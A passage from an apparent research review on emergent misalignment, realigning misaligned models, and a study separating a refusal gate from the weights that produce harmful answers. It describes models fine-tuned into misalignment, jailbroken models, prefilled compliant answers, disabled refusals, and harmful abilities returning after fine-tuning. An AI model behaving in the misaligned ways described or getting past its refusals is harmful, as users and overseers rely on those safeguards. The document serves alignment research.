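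Most of the 432 combinations ended with almost no misaligned answers on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. How closely the two datasets matched made little difference. By contrast, misalignment had appeared most strongly when the test used the same task as the bad training data.

Good summaries of sports articles can't by themselves teach a model how to give medical advice, so the retraining must have drawn on something the model already had. This could have come from safety training or from pretraining. Wang and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to characters learned in pretraining, and the model could have learned a helpful, careful character there too. Misaligning and realigning a base model in the same way would help separate the two explanations, because a base model has had no safety training.

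The grid also doesn't test how quickly realignment works, because each realignment used 4,100 examples, as many as the misalignment, and the same training settings. A model might be able to learn a new skill from that much data.

#### Learning from an aligned teacher

The same team also retrained misaligned models using an aligned model as a teacher. In one version, the student wrote its own answers to ordinary prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability it assigned to each token the student chose. This reduced misalignment almost to its original level, as did training on text written by the teacher. A misaligned teacher made its students more misaligned, but this effect was weaker, and the students never became as misaligned as the teacher.

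Askin and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the models had already received extensive safety training. Filtering may explain some of it, because they removed visibly misaligned answers from the training text written by a misaligned teacher but kept everything an aligned teacher wrote. An aligned teacher also supplies the missing behaviour, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues' safety vector does.

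#### The effect of longer answers

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found that a few dozen examples are enough to realign a model. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. Misaligned answers fell sharply after only 40 safe examples. The safe advice also seemed to make the model resistant to the risky advice, since it stayed aligned when the risky training resumed.

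They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the apparent immunity disappeared and they could misalign the realigned model again. Length may have mattered because long answers contain more text to learn from, so 40 long answers may amount to more training than 40 short ones.

According to the abstract, the rapid realignment largely disappeared too. The detailed results support this less clearly, because they mainly describe how the realigned model became vulnerable again, and they come from one model and eight test questions. The critique still weakens any claim that safety training must have survived because safe behavior returned after a few examples, unless the good and bad answers had similar lengths. It matters less for the 432-run grid, where realignment used thousands of examples, although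 longer good answers could have helped there as well.

Realignment may not simply be misalignment in reverse. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that different training methods work best for misaligning and realigning models, and that the best method for realigning makes models less useful.

### A refusal gate and a separate source of harmful answers

Whether safety training survives may depend on which part of it one means. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, distinguish between a gate that decides whether to refuse and the mechanism that writes a harmful answer once the gate is open. They studied the second by deleting weights. For a weight *w*, setting it to zero changes the loss on a harmful answer by approximately

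$$L(0)-L(w)\approx -\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

If this value is large and positive, the model depends on that weight to produce the answer. The team collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model, ranked the weights by this value, and excluded any that also mattered for following ordinary instructions. They then set the remaining top-ranked weights to zero.

Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights made harmful answers much rarer. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. The effect held when the researchers prefilled the start of a compliant answer, and when they disabled refusals as well. When the model could not refuse, it often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer. General abilities stayed largely intact, although the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests, such as questions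 about personal finance.

The weights also seem to contribute to harmful answers in general, since deleting the ones identified from requests about malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm too. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. Refusal and the ability to write harmful answers could each be disabled while leaving the other intact.

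#### What alignment training adds

This study includes the comparison with base models that most restoration experiments lack. Deleting weights to prevent harmful answers generally damaged other abilities in pretrained models, but in their aligned versions it sharply reduced harmful answers with little such damage. The main exceptions were pretrained Qwen models, which already refused some requests and in which the ability to give harmful answers was partly separate from other abilities.

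Instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce this separation. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Orgad and colleagues describe as lacking explicit alignment training, showed none once they disabled refusals. In Olmo 3, the separation after SFT depended largely on refusal and disappeared when they disabled refusals. From the DPO stage onwards, they could impair harmful answers even in a model that couldn't refuse. DPO had barely changed Olmo 3's safety scores, so it appears to have reorganised something that those scores don't measure.

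Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of alignment training from that of more training in general. Their method also identifies weights that are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient to produce them, since a model with only those weights wouldn't work.

One of their follow-up experiments illustrates why quick relearning is weak evidence of survival. After deleting the weights by setting them to zero, they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, and most of the ability to write harmful answers returned. The original weights could not have survived, but the models had kept the underlying knowledge and could rebuild a way of using it. Refusals might return after fine-tuning for the same reason, even if the original connection between recognising harm and refusing were gone.

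Emergent misalignment appears to depend on different weights from those needed for harmful answers, since deleting the latter didn't prevent it. Deleting a separate small set of weights before training on bad advice did reduce it, and the models still learned to give the bad advice. Deleting weights identified using one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another kind.

The same deletion method could test whether benign fine-tuning leaves part of alignment training in place. Researchers could apply it to a base model, its instruct version and a copy of the instruct model that has stopped refusing after training on Alpaca. If harmful answers were as easy to isolate from ordinary abilities in the Alpaca-trained copy as in the instruct model, but harder to isolate in the base model, fine-tuning would have removed the refusals without undoing the deeper reorganisation.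 If they were as hard to isolate in the copy as in the base model, fine-tuning would have undone that reorganisation too.
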